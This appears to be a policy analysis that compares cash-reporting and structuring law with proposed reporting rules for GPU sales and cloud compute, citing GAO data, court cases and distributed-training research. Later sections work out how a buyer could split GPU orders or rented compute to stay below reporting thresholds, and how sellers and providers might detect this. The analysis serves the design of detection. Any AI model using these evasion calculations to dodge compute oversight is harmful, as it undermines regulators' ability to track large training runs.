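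In October 2024, TD Bank and its parent pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.8 billion, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* describes as its largest penalty ever under the Act. Few banks can have performed this badly, so the case does not show that most CTRs name the wrong person. But Sze told investigators that he had tried many financial institutions and that TD was by far the most permissive. In 2019, TD's compliance managers noticed that launderers in another scheme, who withdrew cash in Colombia, were moving to TD after other banks had tightened their controls.

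A reporting system that covers many firms is likely to be weakest where evaders are most active. If a front company bought GPUs for a hidden user, the resulting report could be correct about the size of the order but wrong about who wanted the chips.

### Seizures from people with legal money

Before Sze began depositing cash at TD, the IRS was taking money from much smaller businesses for staying under the limit. It used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property by showing that it was involved in an offense, without having to convict the owner. To seize a bank account, agents needed a warrant based on probable cause. To keep the money if the owner contested the seizure, the government had to show that structuring was more likely than not, even if the money itself was legal.

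Jeff Hirsch and his two brothers supplied candy and snacks to convenience stores on Long Island, New York, and many of their customers paid in cash. The IRS seized their company's entire bank account, more than $446,000, without charging them with a crime, and returned the money after they sued, according to the Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes*. One of their lawyers explains in Procedurally Taxing's *IRS Seizure of Assets Using Anti-Structuring Laws* that their accountant had advised them to keep cash deposits below $10,000. He argues that the brothers lacked the intent the offense requires. Their bank statements could not show whether they had it, because the pattern of deposits would look the same with or without that intent.

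The Institute for Justice, the public-interest law firm that represented the Hirsches, used IRS data on such cases in its report *Too Easy to Seize*. It found that the IRS seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 suspected structuring cases from 2005 to 2012, and that annual seizures increased fivefold over the period. At least a third of the cases were based only on a series of cash transactions. The firm campaigns against civil forfeiture, so its examples may be one-sided, but a later government audit reached a harsher conclusion about where the money came from.

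TIGTA took a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets through civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring. In 252 of the 278 cases where it could determine the source of the money, or 91 percent, it found no evidence that the money came from a crime or was involved in one, apart from the alleged structuring. Most of the 252 involved businesses that handle cash, such as restaurants and gas stations. Some, including pawn shops and scrap dealers, had withdrawn cash to buy goods rather than deposited it.

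The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, about $74,000 per case.

Agents usually seized the money first and interviewed the owner afterward, often on the same day. Many owners did not yet know about the seizure when they answered questions that helped establish their knowledge and intent. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered it. Some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged what they called "quick hit" seizures, followed by a negotiated settlement. Only one owner in the 252 cases pursued her case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

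Money may also have influenced the choice of cases. State, local and other federal agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80 percent of the proceeds. The government kept $57.5 million from civil structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, and had approved $25.3 million of that for these agencies.

The government had a serious defense of the practice. Section 5324 applies to legal and illegal money alike, and the IRS told the auditors that it had clear authority to make the seizures and had largely acted under the direction of local federal prosecutors. In 2015, the Attorney General called the structuring laws critical tools for protecting the financial system, even as the Justice Department restricted their use. There is also a practical argument against requiring the government to prove an illegal source before it acts against someone who evaded the reports.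 The government asks for reports partly because it cannot tell where cash comes from, so this requirement would best protect the people who hid the source most successfully.

TIGTA's findings partly support the defense. The auditors thought that the transactions in many cases formed a compelling pattern and might point to tax avoidance. Since the IRS generally did not refer these cases for a tax audit, the 21 established violations could be an undercount. But the lack of referrals is also a reason to doubt the seizures, because agents who suspected tax evasion could have examined the tax returns before taking the money. The IRS program's stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the auditors concluded that it had mostly not been doing so.

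In October 2014, shortly before a *New York Times* article brought the seizures wide attention, the IRS changed its policy so that it would no longer seize money from legal sources for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. Investigations with civil structuring seizures dropped from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. From June 2016, the IRS also wrote to owners who had lost money, telling them how to ask for it back.

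An agency can reverse its own policy, so some members of Congress wanted a statute. In April 2017, days after the audit came out, they reintroduced a bill to restrict the seizures, as Money Laundering News (2017) reported. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 then barred the IRS from seizing structured money unless it came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime. Structuring legal money to evade a report is still a crime punishable by prison.

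### When is a $9,900 deposit suspicious?

Banks face a milder version of the same problem when they decide whether to file a SAR. They can easily program a computer to find deposits between $9,000 and $10,000, but this search can't identify which customers are trying to avoid a report. A bank that files on all of them protects itself from accusations of missing something, but also reports many people who are just depositing the day's takings.

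On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and four other federal regulators published guidance saying that a bank does not have to file a SAR merely because a customer makes one or more transactions at or near $10,000. The regulators also said that banks need not document a decision not to file. In announcing the guidance, FinCEN said it wanted institutions to stop "needlessly expending resources" on work that does not give investigators critical information.

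The guidance does not change the law. Banks must still have programs designed to detect structuring, and they may still use software that flags deposits near the limit. But they must file only if they have some reason beyond the amount to suspect evasion. For example, a bank has such a reason when a customer starts to deposit $10,400, hears about the CTR and takes back $500. A shop's $9,900 deposit is not enough unless the bank knows something else about the shop, such as that it normally takes in far less cash or that its owner made a similar deposit at another branch an hour earlier.

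## How useful have the cash reports been to investigators?

Investigators value CTRs mainly as records to search once they have a suspect. They open only a small share of the reports, and few agencies can say how many cases began with one. Most of the evidence comes from GAO's 2024 review, which Congress asked for in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020.

GAO analyzed data on the roughly 167 million CTRs that financial institutions filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, including which ones law enforcement had opened. It also surveyed all 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies that could search the reports directly. About 60 percent replied, and GAO weighted their answers to represent the whole group.

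In the survey, an estimated 96 percent of agencies said they had used CTRs since January 2021, and 91 percent called them important to investigations or prosecutions. But agencies opened only about 9 million of the decade's reports, or 5.4 percent, through FinCEN's online portal.

Both findings can be true. About half of the agencies opened fewer than 500 CTRs a year, but an agency that finds a crucial bank account in one of them has good reason to call the reports important. The survey probably favors CTRs, though, because every agency in it had already signed up for access and none of them pays banks' filing costs.

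### What it means to open a report

GAO counted a CTR as accessed through the portal if someone at a law enforcement agency opened it on screen or downloaded it. This can overstate use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. It can also understate use, because search results display some details from each CTR, and an investigator who finds what she needs there leaves no record of access. If she downloads a report and sends it to five colleagues, that still counts as one access.

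The share of CTRs that agencies open can be a misleading measure of how useful the reports are. Agencies opened 95 percent of the CTRs that name more than 500 people or businesses, by far the highest rate for any group. But such a report turns up in a search for any of the names in it, and some officials told GAO that these reports are likely to produce false matches.

The 5.4 percent also leaves out use by agencies that copy FinCEN's data into their own systems. GAO could include most of this use only for fiscal year 2023, when agencies accessed between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the decade's reports, or less than 3 percent. Even this figure probably overstates use in one respect, because the system used by the IRS's criminal investigators records an access whenever someone loads a page containing information from a CTR, even if that person was looking for something else.

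Agencies had little time to open reports filed in 2023, but they had opened only a modestly larger share of older ones. By the end of fiscal year 2023, they had used the portal to open 7.6 percent of the reports from fiscal year 2014.

A report that no one has opened may still be useful, because investigators search the whole database and nobody can know in advance which names they will need. But the same argument would justify collecting almost any record about almost anyone. To judge whether CTRs are worth collecting, one would want to know how many investigations they started or helped to finish.

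Few agencies can say how useful CTRs have been, because only an estimated 13 percent track their use of them. Of the 23 agencies that described how they track it, two mentioned outcomes. Officials at four agencies said they leave CTRs out of court records and other evidentiary documents, and some agencies may do this to avoid revealing their methods. The lack of figures on convictions therefore does not show that CTRs lead to no convictions.

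### Searching for a suspect and finding a new one

Suppose an investigator searches for the name of a man she suspects of selling drugs and finds a CTR from a bank she didn't know he used. The report gives her an account number, and she can then ask the bank for its records. About 75 percent of agencies said that unique account information was very important in making CTRs useful.

Investigators ordinarily use CTRs to develop leads in existing investigations. An estimated 91 percent of agencies did so at least occasionally, and 47 percent searched CTRs as standard practice in every case. Immigration and customs agents have used them to identify suspects they knew only by nicknames. The FBI checked the people it was investigating against CTRs filed between October 2020 and July 2022 and found the most matches in its program on organized crime and drugs, where about 20 percent of the main subjects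 had at least one CTR.

Starting a new case from a CTR is harder because the investigator has no name to search for and most large cash transactions are legal. An estimated 67 percent of agencies said they at least occasionally used CTRs to identify the need for a new investigation. But in interviews, officials from many agencies said they didn't usually start this way, and some said they more often started with a SAR.

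The best available count comes from the IRS's criminal investigators, who began about 35 cases a year from CTRs in fiscal years 2020 to 2022. Financial institutions were filing around 18 million CTRs a year, so there was about one case for every 500,000 reports. The true yield must be higher, because other agencies also start cases from CTRs and rarely count them. Even if it were ten times as high, an official reading CTRs at random would have to read about 50,000 to find one that started a case.

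Tax investigators compare CTRs with tax returns, company records and bank records to find people whose cash doesn't match what they declared. A contractor who cashes $400,000 in checks may be running a legitimate business, but investigators have a reason to look closer if his tax return reports an income of $60,000. According to IRS officials, projects of this kind led to 40 investigations of pandemic relief fraud, involving about $66 million, and another 49 investigations related to casinos.

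An agency collecting reports on GPU purchases would mostly be trying to find buyers it did not already know about, and CTRs have been less productive for that purpose. It would probably need an equivalent of the tax return, meaning an independent record of what each buyer claims to own or do.

### Would SARs be enough?

Most agencies said they could have managed without CTRs. An estimated 90 percent said they could have used SARs instead, and 64 percent said they could have done so with similar efficiency. For bank records, the figures were 91 percent and 51 percent.

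But when GAO asked about abolishing CTRs and relying on SARs to identify suspicious cash, 75 percent of agencies said the change would hurt them. This looks inconsistent with being able to do most of the work with SARs, and part of the explanation may be that people seldom volunteer to give up a free source of information. A better reason is that SARs might not cover every case, since a launderer who looks respectable to his bank may appear only in CTRs. Officials from many agencies also said that CTRs were more likely to be accurate than other sources, or contained details missing elsewhere, such as the name of the person who brought in a company's cash.

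When GAO asked agencies about replacing CTRs with automatic reports on all cash transactions, 55 percent expected the change to hurt their work and 28 percent expected it to help. But six of the 13 banks and credit unions GAO interviewed thought that sending FinCEN every cash transaction, without having to prepare a report, would reduce their burden more than any other alternative.

Another reason to keep CTRs, even if investigators could find the same facts in SARs, is that banks file many SARs because customers were trying to avoid a CTR.

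### Does the limit make criminals easier to notice?

Officials from most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about CTRs and change their behavior to avoid them. Many saw this as a strength of the system, because criminals who split their cash have to behave in ways that banks can notice. Drug enforcement officials said that most drug sellers try to stay under $10,000 but may, without meaning to, create patterns that lead to a SAR, or to a CTR when the bank adds up their deposits. On this view, the limit can be useful even if investigators never open most CTRs.

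A low reporting limit makes a drug dealer who wants to avoid it visit more tellers, and any of them might become suspicious. If he has $100,000, he needs at least ten deposits to keep each one from exceeding $10,000. If the limit were $30,000, he would need only four. Suppose, for illustration, that each deposit has an independent 5 percent chance of prompting a SAR. His chance of causing at least one would be about 40 percent with ten deposits and 19 percent with four.

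In reality the chances aren't independent, and a careful dealer can lower the risk by using many banks. He would still have to spend time on this or recruit helpers, even if nobody noticed.

The limit may also help prosecutors prove structuring. They must show that the suspect knew about the limit, and Homeland Security investigators told GAO that raising it could make that harder.

Banks report a lot of structuring. SARs listed more than 900,000 structuring activities in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. One SAR can list several types of structuring, and some of these activities involved avoiding rules other than the CTR requirement, such as record-keeping limits for money transfers. GAO found over 575,000 SARs in fiscal year 2023 that reported an attempt to avoid a CTR.

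Investigators seem to give a structuring SAR more attention than a CTR. They opened structuring SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. They opened CTRs about 2.5 million times in 2023, over five times as often, but there were roughly 20 times as many CTRs as structuring SARs. The comparison is rough because the years differ and both figures include repeat visits.

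Neither total measures how much structuring banks miss. If banks report 500,000 customers in a year, the number actually structuring could be 300,000, with many innocent people among those reported, or several million. An increase could mean that more people are splitting their cash, that banks have bought better software, or that compliance staff are filing on doubtful cases to protect themselves.

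A researcher could learn more from a large sample of all cash deposits, including those too small to report. If deposits just below $10,000 were much more common than those slightly smaller or larger, some customers would probably be avoiding the limit. GAO's data can't support this test because almost all of its transactions are above $10,000. The test would also miss anyone who avoids the limit by making $4,000 deposits, and it couldn't distinguish a drug dealer from a candy wholesaler who kept his deposits small on his accountant's bad advice.

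Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that customers who seem uncomfortable giving personal details will cancel a large transaction or break it up. The limit therefore makes some people look suspicious who would otherwise have deposited their money in one visit, and the earlier IRS seizures showed that such people can lose their money. The limit plausibly exposes criminals, and investigators who work with the reports believe it does. But these figures don't show what share of criminals it exposes, or how many harmless customers banks report for each criminal exposed.

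### What the reports cost

FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file and that all CTRs together cost filers $54.7 million a year. GAO divided this by the roughly 16 million reports filed in 2019 and got about $3.40 per report. FinCEN's 2024 update implies about $3.70 per report.

Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed thought FinCEN's cost estimates were reasonable. Others put the cost at between $10 and $81 per report. Many said FinCEN had left out the work of checking a report before filing it. One representative said a branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes. Casinos especially struggle with players who haven't joined their membership programs, and sometimes use surveillance to work out who handled which cash. Industry representatives said it usually takes 7 to 12 hours to review and add up one day's transactions.

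These estimates may conflict less than they appear to. Three large banks file nearly 30 percent of all CTRs, and FinCEN recognized that fully automated filers spend far less per report than others. The average cost could therefore be low even if a small bank pays a lot per report. The 20.9 million CTRs filed in fiscal year 2023 would have cost about $71 million at $3.40 each and $1.7 billion at $81 each, but the largest filers probably pay much less than $81 per report.

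The American Bankers Association, a trade group, has also called FinCEN's estimate far too low. In its survey of member banks, more than a quarter of respondents said that CTRs took up between 25 and 50 percent of their spending on Bank Secrecy Act compliance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges FinCEN to rethink currency transaction report requirements* (2024). The association argued that banks could not devote these resources to suspicious activity. It was lobbying for a change, and banks with high costs may have been more likely to answer. Still, if the survey is roughly right, CTRs, which require no judgment, take up staff time that banks could otherwise spend on suspicious activity reports, which do require it.

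The reports also burden customers. Employees who deposit cash for a business may have to give their personal details repeatedly, and some refuse or walk out. Privacy advocates told GAO that a vast database of mostly legal transactions could be used for surveillance.

### Should the limit be higher?

Nobody seems to know why the reporting threshold is $10,000. FinCEN officials told GAO that the Treasury did not record its reasons in 1972, and that the figure may have come from a 1945 rule about large cash transactions. The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. Adjusted for inflation since 1972, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The bankers' association adjusts from the 1940s instead and gets nearly $170,000.

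As prices rose, more ordinary transactions exceeded the reporting threshold. Annual filings increased by 62 percent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, and inflation was probably one cause. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number of CTRs in 2023 by 65 percent. Fully adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

This would save a lot of work but also remove most of the reports that investigators open. The table is calculated from GAO's figures on CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and opened through the portal in the same period.

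| If the limit had been | Share of all CTRs removed | Share of opened CTRs removed |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 64% | 59% |
| $30,000 | 79% | 74% |
| $50,000 | 89% | 84% |
| $72,880 | 93% | 89% |

The size of a transaction had only a modest effect on whether agencies opened the report. They opened 5 percent of currency transaction reports for $20,000 or less and 8.5 percent of those above $72,880. In the survey, 72 percent of agencies said that reports above $50,000 were no more or less useful than smaller ones. A higher reporting threshold would therefore remove nearly the same share of useful reports as of useless ones.

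The same could happen with a limit on GPU purchases if large buyers split their orders.

An estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies said that raising the reporting limit would hurt their work, and 52 percent said they would benefit from lowering it. The IRS's criminal investigators objected most strongly to raising it. GAO had suggested that FinCEN could reduce filings, for instance by raising the limit, without making CTRs less valuable to law enforcement. The investigators said a higher limit would seriously harm their work, and they had told GAO that it would leave them with fewer leads to review. GAO replied that it recognized the value of the CTRs that agencies actually use, and that raising the limit was only one option.

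The table supports the investigators on this point, but it can't show how much they would lose, because they may open reports they don't need. Most agencies said they could have used SARs instead.

Another option is to exempt more customers who handle cash for ordinary reasons. In fiscal year 2023, agencies accessed between 1.5 and 1.8 percent of the decade's CTRs on gas stations, restaurants and food stores, compared with 2.3 percent of all CTRs. The IRS investigators supported more exemptions for such businesses if their banks considered them low-risk. These exemptions would at least cut reports by something other than size, but the difference in access is modest, and an exempt restaurant would attract money launderers. Reports from money services businesses would be a poor choice for cuts, because agencies accessed nearly 10 percent of their recent CTRs that year, compared with less than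 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions.

FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused CTRs and said it would address this in reviews that Congress had already required. Those reviews were due in January 2022.

In October 2025, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott and eight other senators introduced a bill to raise the cash-reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). The House bill would do the same and raise some SAR minimums from $5,000 to $10,000. A House committee approved it 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal, and reported it to the full House on March 19, according to the U.S. Congress' *H. R. 1799* (2026).

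Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) also pressed FinCEN to act, writing in a June 9 letter that they were "deeply disappointed" that its proposed rule on anti-money-laundering programs did not address the thresholds. They put the annual cost of Bank Secrecy Act compliance at $59 billion, according to a summary of the letter by the law firm Orrick (2026). By FinCEN's estimate, CTRs account for about a thousandth of that cost.

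In July, FinCEN Director Andrea Gacki told lawmakers that senior Treasury officials might take steps to raise the thresholds, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House committee that the department was "actively working on threshold increases based on customer tenure," according to PYMNTS. A bank might then have to report less about a shop it had served for twenty years than about one that opened an account last month. The threshold was still $10,000 when he testified. On November 17, FinCEN proposed changes to how banks identify the owners of their corporate customers, but the proposal does not extend to other Bank Secrecy Act requirements, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

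## Could a limit on each GPU sale expose a buyer who splits the order?

The simplest GPU rule would copy the CTR and require a report whenever one sale reaches a fixed number of GPUs. If the number were eight, a company trying to avoid reports would buy seven at a time. Splitting a GPU order is in one respect harder than splitting cash. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of three banks still has $27,000 to spend, but seven GPUs at each of three sites do not form a 21-GPU cluster. The rule could therefore work either because someone notices the purchases or because the buyer's GPUs are hard to use together.

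### Buying 20,500 graphics cards, seven at a time

Take a company that plans a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about half the estimate for GPT-4, and the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more. The company wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and its GPUs average 30 percent of their peak speed. To find how many it needs, divide the size of the run by what one GPU can do in that time:

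GPUs needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × 0.3 × 7.8 million)

An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training, according to Rahman's hardware figures. One H100 completes about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so the run needs about 4,300 of them.

The company could use gaming cards instead. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, the product page for a high-end card, advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. Such figures usually refer to much lower-precision arithmetic than training requires, so this estimate uses an assumed speed of 210 trillion for 16-bit work. At that speed, the company needs about 20,500 cards. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Specs*, a third-party listing, gives a 16-bit speed twice as high, which would halve the number of cards and purchases.

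A seller who must report sales of eight or more GPUs would report every sale of a standard server, because these servers contain eight data-center GPUs and are sold whole. The company would need about 540 servers, so buying each from a different reseller would still produce about 540 reports. But this protection depends on how manufacturers package the chips. Research workstations can hold as few as four GPUs, and about 1,100 of those, bought separately, would provide the same computing power without triggering a report.

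Splitting orders to avoid reports would be even easier with gaming cards. The company could buy its 20,500 cards in about 2,900 purchases of seven, or eight purchases a day for a year, and no seller would have to report any of them. If the rule left out gaming cards, the company wouldn't have to split its orders.

The table shows how many purchases would keep the company out of the reports at different reporting thresholds.

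| Sellers report sales of | Purchases of RTX 5090 cards | Purchases of eight-H100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more GPUs | 20,500 | Not possible |
| 8 or more | 2,900 | Not possible |
| 9 or more | 2,600 | 540 |
| 50 or more | 420 | 90 |
| 100 or more | 210 | 45 |
| 1,000 or more | 21 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from eight GPUs to nine makes little difference to someone buying gaming cards, but sellers would no longer have to report single-server orders. With a threshold of 100, close to the number in Grunewald and Fist's draft rule on transfers abroad, the company needs only 45 orders of 12 servers each to stay below it. Their rule is stricter than a limit on each sale because it adds up transfers over three months. A threshold of two would force the company to buy its cards one at a time to avoid a report, but sellers would also have to report every hobbyist who bought a pair.

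The results change with the other assumptions too. A company willing to train for a year instead of 90 days needs about a quarter as many GPUs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's law applies, needs ten times as many.

### Three true flags and ten thousand false ones

A seller might still notice something odd about a purchase below the limit, just as a bank may file a SAR on a customer who never triggers a CTR. Suppose each of the 2,900 purchases has an independent 0.1 percent chance of making the seller suspicious enough to report it. The chance that no purchase is reported is then 0.999^2,900, or about 5 percent, so the chance of at least one report is about 95 percent.

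This defense is weaker than it sounds because sellers would also report innocent customers. If they flagged 10 million lawful purchases at the same rate, they would send the agency 10,000 false flags along with about three true ones. An investigator who picked a flag at random would have about one chance in 3,400 of picking a purchase by the company. The 10 million is an illustration, not an estimate of the market, but even 1 million lawful purchases would produce 1,000 false flags, still far more than the true ones.

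An agency could review 10,000 flags in a year with five or six people spending an hour on each. But the reviewers would have trouble telling straw buyers from legitimate ones, because buying seven graphics cards is legal and either kind of buyer could say that he renders animations for a living.

Sellers may be better than this at telling suspicious customers from ordinary ones. If they flagged 1 percent of the company's purchases and still only 0.1 percent of lawful ones, the agency would receive 29 true flags along with 10,000 false ones. If sellers caught only three of the company's purchases, they could wrongly flag no more than about one lawful purchase in 3.4 million for half the flags to be true, and no shop assistant is that accurate. The agency would do better to look for connections between flags, such as a shared delivery address or payment card, because 29 flags with the same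 address would stand out even among 10,000 false ones.

The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that each purchase's chance of being reported is independent of the others. But the purchases have a common organizer, and the same people probably make many of them. Suppose 50 straw buyers make 58 purchases each, and a seller's suspicion depends entirely on who is buying. Each straw buyer has a 0.1 percent chance of looking suspicious to every seller and otherwise looks suspicious to none. The chance of any report is then about 5 percent instead of 95 percent. The average number of reports is still about three, because sellers report all 58 purchases by any straw buyer who looks suspicious.

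The company can also choose its sellers. Da Ying Sze tried many financial institutions before settling on TD Bank, which he found the most permissive. If one GPU shop in ten never asked questions, a careful buyer would look for those shops and avoid the rest, so the agency could learn very little about that buyer from the average rate of suspicion across all shops.

Salespeople can also help the agency connect purchases, since a customer's fifth visit in a month is more suspicious than the first. The company also has to trust its helpers. Rahman points out that an operation spread over many sites needs many more people to buy, install and maintain the hardware than one data center does, and that any of them could report it. If each of the 50 straw buyers independently had a 2 percent chance of going to the authorities, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one did. One informer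 could help the agency more than thousands of flags, because he might know who paid him. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private evaders, but not against governments, whose employees abroad are hard for another country's program to reach.

### Large buyers that everyone already knows

The reports that sellers did have to file would mostly cover computing power bought by a few well-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but doesn't capture every owner. Epoch AI also cites Nvidia's disclosures that its top four or five customers provided about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026.

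A government can learn that Microsoft buys GPUs without requiring sales reports. The reports could help it count each company's chips more precisely, but the count would still be incomplete. Google designs some of its own chips, and a chip that a company makes for itself may never be sold.

The reports also would not show how much computing power OpenAI or Anthropic uses. As of 2026, both mostly rent it from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI.

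Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. The example company's 4,300 H100s are only about 0.02 percent of the total sold, and less than 0.1 percent of the total excluding the five largest owners' share.

The number of reports need not be overwhelming, though. The remaining 29 percent would be nearly 6 million H100 equivalents, which would have produced about 725,000 reports over several years if they had all been H100s sold in single servers. US financial institutions filed 20.9 million CTRs in fiscal year 2023. The real number of server reports would probably be very different, since many customers buy dozens of servers at once and older chips count as only a fraction of an H100. But a database of this size is easy to search, and a company that bought 540 servers in its own name would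 be near the top of any list of buyers outside the cloud industry.

A rule that covered gaming cards would lose this advantage. With a threshold of eight cards per sale, it would mostly add reports on small businesses, and a company that bought seven at a time would still go unreported.

### Can scattered GPUs train one model?

A person who splits up cash usually wants to recombine it, because he can't easily buy a house from thirty bank accounts. He can combine the money in minutes by wire transfer, although the transfers leave records. A company that splits up its GPU purchases must either move the cards to one place or make them work together from a distance.

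Moving the cards into one building would also create evidence. If each card draws about 600 watts, 20,500 of them draw about 12 megawatts before cooling. The company would need a building with an industrial power connection, and the electricity supplier would know about it. It could use several smaller buildings instead, but then it would again have to train across separate sites. A limit on sales would not help the agency find any of these buildings, because sellers would not have to record where the cards went next.

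Distance long made it impractical to train a large model on GPUs spread across many sites. According to Epoch AI, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), would take 5,000 years over a typical internet connection using an ordinary method that exchanges full updates after every step. Low-communication training removes much of the delay by exchanging less data less often.

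The largest well-documented run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the run in *Covenant-72B*. Participants trained the model over the internet and earned rewards for contributing computing power through a blockchain-based system. As in DiLoCo, each participant trained a full copy of the model, for 20 minutes at a time. The participants then exchanged their changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146, which took about 70 seconds. Their GPUs were therefore training about 94.5 percent of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 82 percent, with a model of 10 billion parameters and up to 112 H100s.

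The result was a usable model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and LLaMA 2, released in 2023, is far weaker than the best models of 2026. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, used slightly more text than Covenant-72B, but the version Lidin's team tested scored only 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four answers.

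Covenant-72B is weaker evidence for the company in the example than it first appears. Rahman puts the run at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of what the company needs. Each participant had to hold the whole model, which required at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s. At most 20 participants contributed to any one update, so the run depended on a small number of powerful machines. A limit of eight GPUs per sale would have flagged the purchase of each machine.

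A buyer of gaming cards has a harder problem because an RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory. Seven of them have 224, much less than a large model needs during training. *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos AI's announcement of its own distributed training run, criticizes the Covenant approach because the participant with the least memory determines how large the model can be. It puts the cost of running eight B200s at about $50 an hour, a price that keeps almost everyone from joining.

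Developers can get around the memory limit by dividing the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a public run in which each machine held only one of the model's seven parts. Each batch of text passed through seven machines in turn, one for each part, and machines with the same part occasionally averaged a small share of their numbers. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

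The Pluralis-8B training run is the closest test of what someone could do with thousands of gaming cards, and it was small. It used 500 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the common estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. That is one four-hundredth of the run in the example. It also processed only 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. If the company in the example lost as much efficiency, it would need about 32,500 cards, bought in 4,600 purchases of seven. Its run would probably lose more, because it is 400 times as large.

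In smaller experiments by Avraham and colleagues, training a model of about 1 billion parameters still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. Training got worse when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging, but recovered after the system dropped the failing machines. A buyer might therefore be able to combine whatever cards were in stock.

Two companies claim to have trained larger models. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, working with China Mobile and using ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connections. Macrocosmos AI also claims to have reached the hundred-billion-parameter scale. Both companies have a commercial interest in holding the record, and a model's parameter count does not show how much training it received. In March 2026, 0G Labs began retraining its model in public and promised to release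 the result, which would let outsiders check at least the second training run.

Rahman's finding that scattered hardware could get past legal limits on training depends on extrapolation. He based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and applied them to up to 250 times as many. He thinks the general conclusion is sound but the exact numbers are quite uncertain, particularly above 10²⁶ FLOP.

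So the company probably couldn't train a competitive model by plugging in its 2,900 parcels of gaming cards wherever they arrived. It would have a better chance if it gathered them at fewer sites, each with enough memory and a good connection. But training across scattered sites is getting easier. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters in 2024, and Covenant-72B had seven times as many about a year later, with less time lost to communication. A reporting rule that relied on scattered GPUs being useless could be out of date soon after it took effect.

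### Splitting rented computing power

Researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a developer splits a training run among cloud accounts or providers. They call it compute structuring, after the banking offense. The developer can train with one provider for a while, save the partly trained model and continue with another. Or it can rent from several providers at once and have the parts of the run exchange updates, as in low-communication training.

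*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a proposal to involve cloud companies in AI regulation, says that one provider can fairly easily spot a training run divided among its own data centers, but that combining information from several companies would be much harder. However, the paper expects that a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold, and it calls finding that many with enough capacity "a formidable challenge." Egan and Heim expect providers to catch one customer posing as several partly through the checks they already use to enforce their terms of service.

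In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) turn these ideas into a procedure for detecting divided training runs. A provider first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that reaches all three is treated as training, and a job that reaches one or two is treated as possible training. The limit on total operations must be far below the legal threshold so that the pieces of a divided run still reach it. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

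The procedure then adds up a customer's jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, someone inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist argue that a developer trying to disguise training as something else, such as weather forecasting, can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training requires.

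Their argument is theoretical rather than based on a trial with real customers. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, and that these providers verify their customers' identities and share information about large jobs. They also accept many false alarms, which seems reasonable when only a few companies can afford such runs.

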